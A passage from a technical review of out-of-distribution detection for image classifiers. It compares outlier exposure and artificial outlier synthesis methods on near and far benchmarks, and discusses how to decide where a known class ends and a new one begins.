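The eight-point gain on CIFAR-100 is large for a benchmark where the best near score without outliers is about one point above MSP. On ImageNet-200, the method gains 1.5 points on near inputs and loses 1.1 on far ones. RegMixup, which trains on blends of known images and needs no outliers, raises MSP's AUROC there to 84.13% near and 90.81% far, so training on real outliers adds only about 0.7 points of near AUROC over RegMixup.

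### Outliers that resemble the test set

Zhang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the resemblance between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets. The two share no classes, but both consist of ImageNet photographs. A perfect score on Tiny ImageNet and 76.6% on CIFAR-10 would produce the near average of 88.30%, so the whole gain could come from Tiny ImageNet. The original paper's gain of 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 makes this plausible.

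But resemblance alone isn't enough. MCD, which uses the same outliers to widen the gap in uncertainty between known and outlying images, scores 77.07% on the CIFAR-100 near group, three points below MSP.

Wang and colleagues found the same dependence with larger datasets. On small images, with 300,000 random pictures as outliers, outlier exposure did well even when the new classes came from the same dataset as the known ones. On the split with four known CIFAR-10 classes and 50 unknown CIFAR-100 classes, the maximum-logit AUROC rose from 91.8% to 98.7%. They then trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on three fine-grained datasets, with one of two outlier sets: Places, a set of scenes, or YFCC15M, a set of 15 million web photographs. These are the AUROCs on the "hard" new classes, those most similar to the known ones:

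| Known classes | Ordinary training (%) | Places as outliers (%) | YFCC15M as outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 75.05 | 75.58 | 72.55 |
| Bird species | 79.33 | 73.83 | 70.28 |
| Car models | 82.24 | 78.69 | 71.34 |
| Aircraft models | 82.55 | 79.19 | 66.63 |

Seven of the eight results with outliers are worse than ordinary training. One explanation is the distance in feature space from each novel test image to its nearest training outliers. Detection got worse as that distance grew. The nearest training images to a novel image were usually outliers for the small datasets, but often not for the large ones. This is a correlation across a handful of dataset pairs, but the formula for $\pi(x)$ predicts it. An unlisted bird looks far more like the known birds than like a kitchen or a street, so $\pi$ stays close to 1.

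This seems to conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues, who concluded that training and test outliers need not be close. They found that a house-number classifier became better at detecting emojis after exposure to natural photographs (96.4% to 99.8%). But emojis are easy to tell from house numbers, so training on almost any images that aren't house numbers would help. Other results in the paper suggest that the choice of outliers matters in harder cases. Exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to CIFAR-10 hardly improved on the baseline. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, going from ten CIFAR-100 outlier classes to 30 raised a precision-based score from 78.5% to 85.1%, and further classes added almost nothing.

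### An added "unknown" class

The classifier could also learn an extra label, "anything else", from the same outliers. Given unlimited data and the same weight $\lambda$, the probability of that label would be $1 - \pi(x)$, so in theory the extra class and outlier exposure learn the same quantity. The extra class gives a cleaner measure of it, because MSP also drops when the classifier is unsure which known class an image belongs to. After outlier exposure, the photograph of a cat beside a dog still has a low MSP, as a novel image would, but its "anything else" probability can stay near zero.

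Li and colleagues tested this design by training a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. They then showed it the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably flag hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Two outlier classes are few, given how much variety helped in the earlier experiments, so the test is better evidence of how the method fails than of how often. Li and colleagues think an "anything else" class can work if its examples share some structure and represent what the system will meet, but that this is unrealistic in self-driving, where each unexpected case is different.

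A result from agriculture looks like the opposite. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy", with 1,600 assorted ImageNet-O pictures as outliers. Flowers served as the near test set:

| Method | AUROC on flowers (%) | AUROC on cars (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 41.5 | 48.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 82.6 | 87.3 |
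| Energy fine-tuning | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Extra "unknown" class | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Energy fine-tuning replaces the uniform target with two margins. It penalises a known image whose energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$ and an outlier whose energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2.$$

All the known images here show apple leaves, so a network pretrained on ImageNet can learn "not an apple leaf" from 1,600 assorted pictures. A flower is a near outlier only compared with a car. A leaf with a sixth condition would be a harder near outlier for this classifier, but no test set contained one. The extra class is also not better in every setting. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive than those trained towards uniform outputs.

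### The cost under changed conditions

Training on outliers does little harm to accuracy on ordinary test images. In OpenOOD v1.5, outlier exposure lowered classification accuracy by about half a percentage point on each of the three datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, saw the CIFAR-10 error fall from 5.16% to 4.26% when they trained with outliers from the start.

Outlier exposure does much more harm to the classification of familiar classes under changed conditions. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without the 597 ImageNet outlier classes, three times each. They measured accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on two other datasets with the same classes, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10 points across these datasets. It improved detection on most of the new-class test sets, but not on handwritten digits.

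They attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain over a large and varied set of inputs. The source of the photographs may also contribute. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as do the outliers, so a network that has learned to treat the look of ImageNet pictures as a sign of novelty would also become uncertain about an ImageNet dog. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues more generally that outliers from a different dataset lead a detector to overfit the covariate shift between the two datasets. But corrupted CIFAR-10 images don't come from ImageNet, so the source of the photographs can't fully explain the loss.

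Training on real outliers does not necessarily worsen a detector's response to changed conditions. With Places as the training outliers, Wang and colleagues found that the AUROC for separating artistic renditions of ImageNet classes from ordinary photographs fell from 86.7% to 80.5%. Full-spectrum detection counts the renditions as familiar, so the lower AUROC is a small improvement.

### Choosing or relabelling the outliers

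If resemblance matters this much, choosing outliers close to the known classes should help. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection of the hardest anomalies improved, but detection of noise got slightly worse. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) selects outliers for training sets in which some classes are rare. It adds up the probability that the network gives to the rare classes and uses the total to collect a balanced mix of outliers that resemble rare classes, common classes or neither. But little research examines how the choice of outliers affects detection, according to *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of methods for spotting unknown objects on roads. *BootOOD* (2025) suggests that even carefully chosen outliers are unlikely to match the fine distinctions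 of a near-OOD task.

In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) change the outliers' labels instead, and they do report near and far results separately. They object that a uniform target trains a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks to rate a school bus as equally likely to be a cat or a truck. They replace that target with the network's own prediction, flattened by a learned temperature $T$. If the logits for a school bus are (0, 0, 4), the network assigns "truck" a probability of 96%. Dividing the logits by $T = 4$ gives a target of 21%, 21% and 58%, which is less confident but still highest for "truck".

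The measure in their comparison is FPR@95, here the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. These are the reductions relative to ordinary outlier exposure, in percentage points:

| Known classes | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.64 | 9.11 |
| ImageNet-200 | 2.02 | 2.10 |

Training on real outliers improves detection of near outliers modestly, and on CIFAR-100 nearly all of the improvement is on far ones. If the training outliers contain no information about the new classes, softer labels can't supply it.

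### When real outliers are worth collecting

Collecting real outliers makes sense when the likely novel inputs are known in advance and easy to photograph. A plankton monitor that often records bubbles and body fragments could train on images of them. The bird and aircraft results suggest that a general web collection is a poor substitute when the novel inputs will be closely related to the known classes. The useful outliers in those cases are other birds and other aircraft, which someone has to find and check.

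A deployed system also collects candidate outliers as it runs. WOODS, one of the methods in Shah's comparison, trains on this kind of unlabelled mixture of known and novel inputs, while limiting how many known inputs it may reject. With a simulated mixture of half apple leaves and half ImageNet-O pictures, it reached 76.2% on flowers, compared with 82.6% for outlier exposure with clean outliers. The novel inputs in a real stream would at least be the right kind, although near ones may be rare.

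Anyone who collects outliers can check what the detector learned by holding whole classes of them out of training, as Li and colleagues in effect did with the hamsters. The most useful classes to hold out are those closest to the known classes, because a detector can do well on distant ones after learning very little. A second test, on familiar classes photographed under new conditions, would show the loss of accuracy that doesn't appear on ordinary test images.

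## How are artificial outliers near the boundary made, and do they help?

Real outliers help with near inputs mainly when they resemble the new classes, and such photographs are hard to find, so researchers have tried making artificial outliers just outside the known classes. Suppose the known inputs, a new class and the training outliers follow normal distributions centred on 0, 5 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary between the known inputs and the outliers is at 10, so the detector accepts almost every input from the new class. If the outliers are centred on 6 instead, the best boundary moves to 3, and the detector flags about 98% of the new class.

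Later work followed two papers from 2018. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Kimin Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They also trained the generator to make images that left the classifier uncertain, and trained the classifier to give every class the same probability on those images. In *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, Neal and colleagues started from a real photograph and searched for a similar generated image that got a low score for every known class. They then trained the classifier to put such images in an extra "unknown" class.

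GAN samples proved unreliable when *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested them with CIFAR-10 as the known data. On one network design, training with GAN samples gave an AUROC of 89.60%, compared with 90.90% for MSP on an ordinary network. On another design, training with GAN samples gave 54.14% and MSP gave 92.46%.

### Sampling outliers among the features

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) makes no images. It works on the features in the next-to-last layer, which have far fewer dimensions than the pixels:

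1. It stores the features of recent training examples, up to 1,000 per class, and computes each class's mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that all classes share.
2. For each class, it draws 10,000 feature vectors from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma)$ and keeps the one with the lowest density.
3. It trains the network to give these "virtual outliers" a high energy and known examples a low one.

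Step 3 adds the following term to the usual training loss, where $E$ is the energy score, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\phi$ is a small network that turns an energy into a novelty score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[-\log \sigma(\phi(E(v)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log\big(1 - \sigma(\phi(E(x)))\big)\big].$$

Du and colleagues add the term only after two-thirds of the training, because early features don't separate the classes well enough to fit the normal distributions.

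To illustrate the density cut-off, suppose a single class has one feature, distributed as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$. VOS samples from this distribution and keeps the samples whose density is below $\epsilon$. The density at distance 3 from the mean is 0.0044, so with $\epsilon = 0.0044$ it keeps the samples beyond ±3. If the two halves of the loss have equal weight, the best possible detector flags exactly the region the outliers come from. The last column of the table gives the results of applying this detector to a new class distributed as $\mathcal{N}(4, 1)$.

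| Cut-off $\epsilon$ | Samples kept | Number kept per 10,000 draws | Known inputs flagged (%) | New-class inputs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Beyond ±1 | 3,173 | 32 | 99.9 |
| 0.054 | Beyond ±2 | 455 | 4.6 | 98 |
| 0.0044 | Beyond ±3 | 27 | 0.27 | 84 |
| 0.0000015 | Beyond ±5 | 0.006 | 0.00006 | 16 |

If the cut-off is too loose, many of the artificial outliers are ordinary members of the class, and the detector learns to reject a third of the known inputs. If it is too strict, the outliers are so far away that most of the new class falls inside the boundary, and VOS would need about 1.7 million draws to find one such outlier. Keeping the lowest-density sample out of 10,000 usually gives an outlier about 4 standard deviations from the mean.

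Du and colleagues found that VOS did worse with looser cut-offs. When they kept ten samples per 10,000 instead of one, the AUROC fell from 83.41% to 74.33%. But the "novel" images in that comparison were photographs of known objects with speckle noise added. These are covariate-shifted in-distribution inputs, so the comparison doesn't show which cut-off is best for new classes.

Virtual outliers are less useful when there are many features, because they can lie farther from the known class than the near class does. In the earlier example with 100 independent features, the squared distance from the known class's centre averages 100 for known inputs and 116 for the near class. The lowest-density sample out of 10,000 has a squared distance of about 160, spread over all 100 features in a random direction. The near class differs from the known class on only one feature, so almost all of its inputs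 are closer to the centre than the virtual outliers are. A detector that flagged only inputs at least as far out as those outliers would catch fewer than 1% of the near class.

In *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, Tao, Du and colleagues (2023) object to assuming that features are normally distributed. Suppose the features of the dog class form two clumps, centred on −5 and 5, because some photographs show a dog's head and others its whole body. The fitted normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. Its density is highest at 0, where there are no dogs, and VOS places its outliers about 20 units from 0.

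The NPOS method uses nearest-neighbour distances instead. It scales the features to length 1, finds the training features whose $k$-th nearest neighbour is furthest away, and treats them as the edge of the known data. It then scatters random candidates around each edge point and keeps the one furthest from the training features. In the two-clump example, the edge includes the inner sides of both clumps, so NPOS can also put outliers in the gap between them.

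NPOS keeps the best candidate even if it isn't good enough. *OVOR* (2024), a paper on teaching a classifier new classes in stages, points out that some NPOS outliers can therefore lie among the training examples. Tao and colleagues report that detection gets worse when the random scatter is too wide, because the outliers then overlap heavily with known data.

### Making outlier images

MixOE, a variant of outlier exposure, needs real outliers but moves them closer to the known classes by blending. A known image $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier $x'$ give a new training image and a matching target, where $U$ assigns the same probability to every class:

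$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x', \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)U.$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.7$, a blend of a dog image and a kitchen image has a target of 73% for "dog" and 3% for every other class. The network should then become gradually less confident as the image changes from a dog to a kitchen. The blends lie on lines between known images and the available outliers, so they resemble a wolf only if the outliers do.

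*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces Dream-OOD, which makes outlier images with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Stable Diffusion turns each class name in a prompt into a vector. Dream-OOD trains an image encoder so that the features of a dog photograph lie close to the vector for "dog". It then picks outlier vectors in this space by the NPOS method, puts each one into the prompt in place of the class name, and generates an image from it. Du and colleagues made 1,000 such images for each of 100 known classes and trained the classifier on them with an energy loss like that of VOS.

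An outlier far from the training features isn't necessarily close to a decision boundary. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, therefore look for the boundary directly. They take the encoder's features $z$ for a known image with label $y$ and change them in small steps that increase the classification loss $\ell$:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.015.$$

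BOOD measures how close a known image is to the boundary by counting the steps its features must move before the classifier $f$ changes its prediction. It selects the 5% of known images with the fewest steps, moves their features across the boundary and two steps further, and uses Stable Diffusion to generate images from the results. This boundary separates known classes from each other, not from new classes. Features just past the boundary between two dog breeds might produce a plausible third breed, but Liao and colleagues note that too many steps can move them into another known class.

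SONA, from Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, starts from a real training photograph and edits it. It adds some noise to the image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, which it steers in three ways:

- in the regions that matter most for the known label, it pushes the image away from that label;
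- in the regions that matter least, it preserves what was there;
- outside the preserved regions, it pushes the image towards a new label.

SONA finds the regions to change by comparing the model's noise predictions with and without the label. In one example, a barn becomes an airliner while much of the scene stays the same. Pairing each outlier with the image it was made from addresses a weakness of collected outliers, which often come from a different source than the known images. Background and style are less useful for telling SONA's pairs apart, so a detector trained on them should rely more on the object.

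### Near and far results

The original papers report large gains. The table compares each method's AUROC with that of the plain energy score in the same paper, averaged over that paper's test sets:

| Method | Known data | Novel test sets | Energy score, no outliers (%) | With artificial outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | CIFAR-10 | Six sets of textures, house numbers and scenes | 91.88 | 94.06 |
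| NPOS | 100 ImageNet classes, fine-tuned CLIP | Living species, textures and two sets of scenes | 94.99 | 98.74 |
| Dream-OOD | 100 ImageNet classes | Same as NPOS | 89.46 | 92.02 |
| BOOD | CIFAR-100 | Five sets of textures, house numbers and scenes | 77.07 | 97.42 |

All of these test sets involve far shift. Some of the gains also shrink when the known data are larger or the comparison is stricter. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Tao and colleagues report 91.22% for NPOS and 91.19% for a version of VOS with the same classification loss. MCM, which uses CLIP with no further training, scores 90.62%.

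OpenOOD v1.5 tests several of these methods on near inputs. These are the near AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues:

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet-200 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 88.03 | 80.27 | 83.34 |
| Energy, no outliers | 87.58 | 80.91 | 82.50 |
| VOS | 87.70 | 80.93 | 82.51 |
| NPOS | 89.78 | 78.35 | 79.40 |
| MixOE | 88.73 | 80.95 | – |
| Outlier exposure with real images | 94.82 | 88.30 | 84.84 |

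VOS improves on the energy score by 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01 points, all smaller than the variation between training runs. Its far results are mixed, with gains of 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on ImageNet-200 but a loss of 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

NPOS has a higher far score than the energy score on ImageNet-200, 94.49% against 90.86%, but its near score is more than three points lower. The nearest-neighbour distance shows the same reversal on this data, probably for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues train NPOS without a final classification layer, so its score has to come from the features. They found that both VOS and NPOS need too much computation to run on ImageNet-1K.

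MixOE uses the same real outliers as ordinary outlier exposure but gains much less from them on both CIFAR datasets. Blending may make the outliers less similar to Tiny ImageNet, and that similarity probably helped outlier exposure on CIFAR-100.

Image generators have better near results, but fewer of them. In an appendix, Liao and colleagues test BOOD with 100 ImageNet classes as the known data on the two near sets from OpenOOD:

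| Method | NINCO (%) | SSB-hard (%) | Near average (%) | Far average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 89.51 | 74.77 | 82.14 | 92.02 |
| BOOD | 89.82 | 80.82 | 85.32 | 92.44 |

BOOD's advantage over Dream-OOD is larger on near inputs than on far ones, as one would expect from outliers closer to the boundary. But nearly all of the near advantage comes from SSB-hard. The near comparison also has no score for a classifier trained without artificial outliers, so it shows that BOOD's outliers are better than Dream-OOD's but not how much either kind helps.

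Yoon and colleagues report a near AUROC of 88.5% for SONA with ImageNet-200 as the known data, about six points above their baselines. This is the strongest near result for artificial outliers on a dataset of that size. It is also higher than the 84.84% that outlier exposure with real images reaches on the ImageNet-200 near group in OpenOOD, although the networks may have been trained differently in the two papers. SONA needs a list of labels from outside the known classes, so the rule about shared classes applies to it too. If the list included the test classes, the generator would make training images of the same classes used to test the detector.

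### Newer tests on related classes

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, argue that near tests are more realistic than far ones, and designed their method, GCOS, for near inputs. Like VOS, GCOS samples outliers in feature space, but it chooses the direction more carefully. For each class, it finds the directions in which the training features vary least and moves away from the class mean along them. It stops where the Mahalanobis distance lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the distances for held-out images from known classes.

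They compared it with other methods on four datasets, with the energy score as the detector in the first row. NCIS is a successor to Dream-OOD that uses a more flexible model of each class:

| Method | Coloured digits (%) | Dog breeds (%) | Factory products (%) | Retinal scans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No artificial outliers | 85.60 | 88.35 | 94.86 | 69.74 |
| VOS | 94.71 | 99.25 | 80.37 | 70.52 |
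| Dream-OOD | 96.00 | 79.00 | 94.69 | 73.35 |
| NCIS | 96.72 | 99.35 | 96.50 | 75.29 |
| GCOS | 99.50 | 99.55 | 95.61 | 79.23 |

Only two of the columns test new classes. The novel inputs in the digit column are the same ten digits in different colours, so they are covariate-shifted ID inputs under the class-based definition. The factory column tests sensory anomaly detection, because its novel products are scratched or broken examples of known products.

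The dog breeds are the closest to a standard near test. The classifier learns ten breeds, including the golden retriever, and the detector has to flag five others, including the Labrador retriever. VOS and GCOS both exceed 99% on this test, while Dream-OOD scores more than nine points lower than using no artificial outliers.

These results are uncertain because the dog test has only 100 known images and the network was trained on fewer than 1,400. MSP also scores 56.15% on the dogs, while the plain energy score gets 88.35%. Two logit-based scores rarely differ that much on the same network, so the rows may come from different training or evaluation set-ups. On the retinal scans, where the novel images show other eye diseases, every kind of artificial outlier helped, and GCOS gained more than nine points.

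### Can artificial outliers restore a lost distinction?

In the earlier two-number example, the network keeps only $h = x_1$, so the new class centred at $(3, 4)$ gets the same feature as the second known class. VOS, NPOS and GCOS all sample values of $h$, so they cannot mark the new class as novel without also rejecting the known one.

Training with virtual outliers also gives the network no reason to recover the second number. They enter the network after the layers that compute the features, so those layers still process only known images. In the example, the second number has the same distribution in both known classes, and it can't help lower the energy of known images either. Karzanov and Detyniecki write that if the feature space doesn't separate normal from abnormal inputs, VOS's artificial outliers may overlap with normal inputs or fall in irrelevant regions.

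This objection is strongest where the network has discarded the information. The experiments with oracle classifiers suggested that ImageNet networks keep most of what a detector needs, in directions that the detector can't identify. Artificial outliers could in principle help the detector use those directions, but a sampler that only has known data can't identify them either. VOS's gains of at most 0.12 points on OpenOOD's near groups are consistent with this. GCOS uses the directions in which known features vary least, and its retinal result suggests that this can help. However, a new class could just as well differ in a direction where known images vary a lot.

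Outlier images pass through the whole network, so if a generator drew an image with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 4$, the training loss would reward the network for keeping $x_2$. Stable Diffusion trained on about five billion captioned images, so it can draw details that a dog classifier has discarded. It could give an animal a wolf's muzzle even if the classifier has no feature for muzzles.

The objection still partly applies to generators. One reason is that in Dream-OOD and BOOD, an encoder trained on the known classes still determines what to draw. The generator fills in the remaining details, but nothing steers it towards those that separate a known class from similar unknown classes. SONA avoids this by naming a new class.

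The second is that the extra knowledge comes from the generator's training data, as it does in pretrained classifiers. Training on Stable Diffusion's pictures of wolves is an indirect form of outlier exposure, since the generator learned from real pictures. The generator may add little for an undescribed species or a type of scan that is rare on the web. Liao and colleagues warn that BOOD may do worse when the known data differ greatly from the diffusion model's training data.

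Outliers from a generator trained on a wide range of images don't always help either. Du and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion to generate images of the 900 ImageNet classes outside their 100 known ones, and trained with those images as outliers. The AUROC was 87.84%, compared with 92.02% for Dream-OOD and 89.46% for the energy score without any outliers. These were far tests, so images of specific neighbouring classes might do better on near ones.

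A diffusion model can also be used as the detector, with no artificial outliers. It is trained to reproduce the known images, not just sort them, which encourages it to keep details that a classifier would drop. The usual method adds noise to an input, has the model remove it, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of novelty. But Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, point out that the model may reconstruct novel inputs as accurately as known ones, or more so. They add a second signal, based on how sensitive the model's internal features are during denoising. The combination improves the average AUROC by about six points over the strongest baselines and gives the best results so far on near-OOD benchmarks. It needs no training beyond that of the diffusion model.

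### Generated outliers that still show a known class

Images generated as outliers may not be novel. Du and colleagues found that averaging the vectors of two class names often produces images that still show a known class. In their own method, only the distance from the training features separates supposed outliers from useful images of known classes. With a small random scatter, the pictures for "jellyfish" still look like jellyfish, and with a large one they become far outliers that don't help. The same procedure with a small scatter around typical training features makes extra training images for the known classes, and these raised classification accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes from 87.28% to 88.46%.

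When generated outliers show a known class by mistake, the harm depends on which known images they resemble. Suppose that dogs are the only known class, that a fifth of the generated outliers show dogs, and that the loss gives equal weight to known images and generated outliers. If the mistaken outliers are spread evenly over all kinds of dog, the best possible network gives a real dog a $0.2/1.2 \approx 17\%$ probability of being novel. A true outlier still gets nearly 100%, so the network still ranks it as more novel than a dog. If the mistaken outliers all resemble the most unusual 5% of dogs, they are $0.2/0.05 = 4$ times as common as real photographs among dogs of that kind, and the network gives those dogs an 80% probability of being novel. Methods that start from known images near the boundary risk this second pattern, because those images are often the unusual ones.

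Liao and colleagues tested an extreme version of this mistake with CIFAR-100 as the known data. They selected the known images closest to a decision boundary and had Stable Diffusion generate new images from their features without first moving those features. The new images should mostly show known classes, but the training treated them all as novel. The AUROC fell to 7.83%, so in about 92% of pairs of one known and one novel image, the detector rated the known image as more novel. Classification accuracy was 76.51%, against 77.64% for the full method, so a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the problem. When they moved the features but started from randomly chosen known images, the AUROC was 89.79%.

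Artificial outliers can also make detection worse when they are made without generating images. In the VOS experiments on object detection, the energy score had an AUROC of 83.69% with no outliers. Using features from the known data with a little noise added as outliers lowered it to 68.02%. Using image regions that the detector had mistaken for background instead lowered it to 63.45%, which Du and colleagues attribute to how close those regions are to the known data.

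SONA can fail in this way too. Yoon and colleagues warn that if it adds too little noise before editing, the image stays almost identical to the original and may confuse the detector. They designed the push away from the known label partly to prevent this.

Generated images also introduce another kind of label error. In Dream-OOD and BOOD, every outlier comes from Stable Diffusion and every known image is a photograph, so a network can lower its loss by recognising traces of the generator. Fakeit, a 2022 method by Mirzaei and colleagues, uses blurry images from a diffusion model as outliers, and a detector trained on them might learn to treat blur as novel. Adding generated images of the known classes to the known training data would make the network less likely to rely on generator traces, and adding blurred photographs of those classes would make it less likely to rely on blur.

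Unlike feature vectors, generated images can be checked by eye, so someone who reviews a sample can remove an "outlier" that is plainly a golden retriever. But the methods aim for the hardest cases, such as an animal halfway between two breeds, and reviewers may not agree on whether it belongs to either.

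## Where does a known class end and a new one begin?

An animal halfway between two breeds is hard to classify as novel or known, but plainer images raise the same problem. In the *ImageNet-OOD* paper, Yang and colleagues consider a classifier that has learned two classes, dogs and vehicles, and receives a photograph of a cat. By the class-based definition the cat is novel, because neither label fits it. But features that separate dogs from vehicles, such as fur and legs, also separate other animals from vehicles, so one could describe the model as a classifier of animals and vehicles that has seen only one kind of animal. The cat is then an unfamiliar example of a known class, which they call a "semantically-grounded covariate shift".

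The training labels alone don't determine which description of a class is right. An ordinary classifier learns only that some photographs belong to class 1 and others to class 2, and "dog or vehicle", "animal or vehicle" and "soft thing or hard thing" all fit every example. These descriptions differ only on inputs missing from the training set, so more photographs of dogs and vehicles wouldn't help. A horse labelled as class 1 would rule out "dog", while a horse labelled as a third class would rule out "animal".

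Vaze and colleagues make the same point with pets. For a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthairs, a poodle and a Sphynx cat are both novel if the classes are breeds, but both familiar if the classes are dogs and cats. They expect less doubt about what defines a class when there are many classes of one kind. With a hundred bird species, for example, it is fairly clear that the classes are divided by species.

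### Does the task settle it?

In the kitchen example, Ahmed and Courville argued that the task decides which differences count. They add that anyone who wants an object classifier to be less certain about an object in an unusual setting is asking for a biased model. Kaur and colleagues similarly define familiar inputs as those the classifier is intended to handle. If a classifier separates sitting birds from flying ones, a bird sitting on snow is familiar even if every sitting bird in training was in a tree. But they treat a photograph as novel if it is too blurry or dark to label, so a photograph of a dog becomes novel at some degree of blur.

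If the task determines what counts as a new class, the same image can belong to a new class for one task and a known class for another. For example, if a model sorts brain scans by the machine that made them, a scan from a new scanner belongs to a new class, but a new disease doesn't change a scan's class.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, tested this idea on DomainNet, a collection of images labelled both by object and by style. They set aside one of the six styles and 50 of the 350 kinds of object. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the remaining images, either to name the object or to name the style. They repeated the experiment with three different held-out styles. These are the AUROCs of MSP:

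| Novel inputs | Trained to name the object (%) | Trained to name the style (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New objects in familiar styles | 75.1 | 51.4 |
| Known objects as quick line drawings | 80.4 | 94.8 |
| Known objects in infographics | 76.2 | 82.4 |
| Known objects as clip art | 53.0 | 84.5 |

The first row comes from the experiment that held out line drawings, and the other two experiments gave similar figures. This row fits the argument, since a model that had learned only styles could hardly detect a new object. The line drawings and infographics fit less well, because the object classifier's MSP score flagged both as novel fairly reliably even though style was irrelevant to its task. The classifier's accuracy fell from 69.4% on familiar styles to 14.5% on line drawings, so it mislabeled many of the images it flagged. On clip art, where accuracy was still 61.7%, detection was close to chance.

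A person can therefore use the task to decide what should count as novel, but a detector trained on that task won't necessarily follow the same rule. Some images also fall between classes whatever the task. Ahmed and Courville mention the liger, a cross between a lion and a tiger, and think a classifier of lions and tigers should give each label a probability of 50%.

### Using a hierarchy to fix the level of detail

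ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from broad to narrow. "Elephant", for example, lies below "mammal", which lies below "animal". One can use such a tree to pick a group of closely related classes, then train on all but one. Ahmed and Courville proposed this for ImageNet's 12 hounds, six spiders and six fungi, among other groups. The classes used in training show how fine the distinctions are, so a held-out spider is clearly meant to be novel.

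It is harder to choose novel classes for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-21K contains broad and narrow categories side by side, so a class can have a different name from every known class and still contain the same objects. Yang and colleagues filtered its classes in four steps to build ImageNet-OOD:

1. They removed the known classes and every class above or below them in the tree. "Frozen dessert" went because it includes the known class "ice cream". An older test set, ImageNet-O, had kept "pastry dough" although "dough" is a known class.
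2. They removed all living things. WordNet mixes biological categories with everyday ones, so "herbivore" is neither above nor below "cattle".
3. They widened each known class to the broadest category that still excludes the other known classes, and removed whatever fell inside it. If the known classes were dogs and vehicles, "dog" would widen to include all animals, and the cat would go. If cats were also known, "dog" would widen only to "canine", which excludes the wolf from the test but not the bear.
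4. They spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

The last step was necessary because some classes are distinct in the tree but not in photographs. A viola looks like a violin unless the two are side by side, so ImageNet's labellers probably confused them. An Aqualung is breathing equipment, but nearly all pictures of one show a scuba diver wearing it, and "scuba diver" is a known class.

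These rules mostly exclude doubtful cases. ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants, so it can't show how a detector would respond to a bird species outside the known classes. The third rule also uses the broadest definition of every known class, but someone who wants a dog classifier may well want it to reject wolves.

Vaze and colleagues used the tree to grade novelty in their Semantic Shift Benchmark. They defined the distance between two classes as the length of the path between them. For each candidate class from ImageNet-21K, they added up the distances to all 1,000 known classes. They then chose 1,000 classes with large totals for an "easy" set and 1,000 with small totals for a "hard" set.

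Summing a candidate's distances to all the known classes can hide one very close relative. Suppose a candidate is one step from one known class and 12 steps from each of the other 999. Its total is 11,989, so it counts as easier than a candidate 11 steps from every known class, whose total is 11,000. But the first candidate could be little more than a variety of a known class.

The benchmark's bird, car and aircraft sets avoid this problem by comparing each new class with the most similar known class. Each bird photograph has labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues described each species by how often its photographs show each attribute, and graded new species by their similarity to the closest known one. They sampled a million ways of choosing 100 known species and kept the one that made the new species hardest to detect by this measure.

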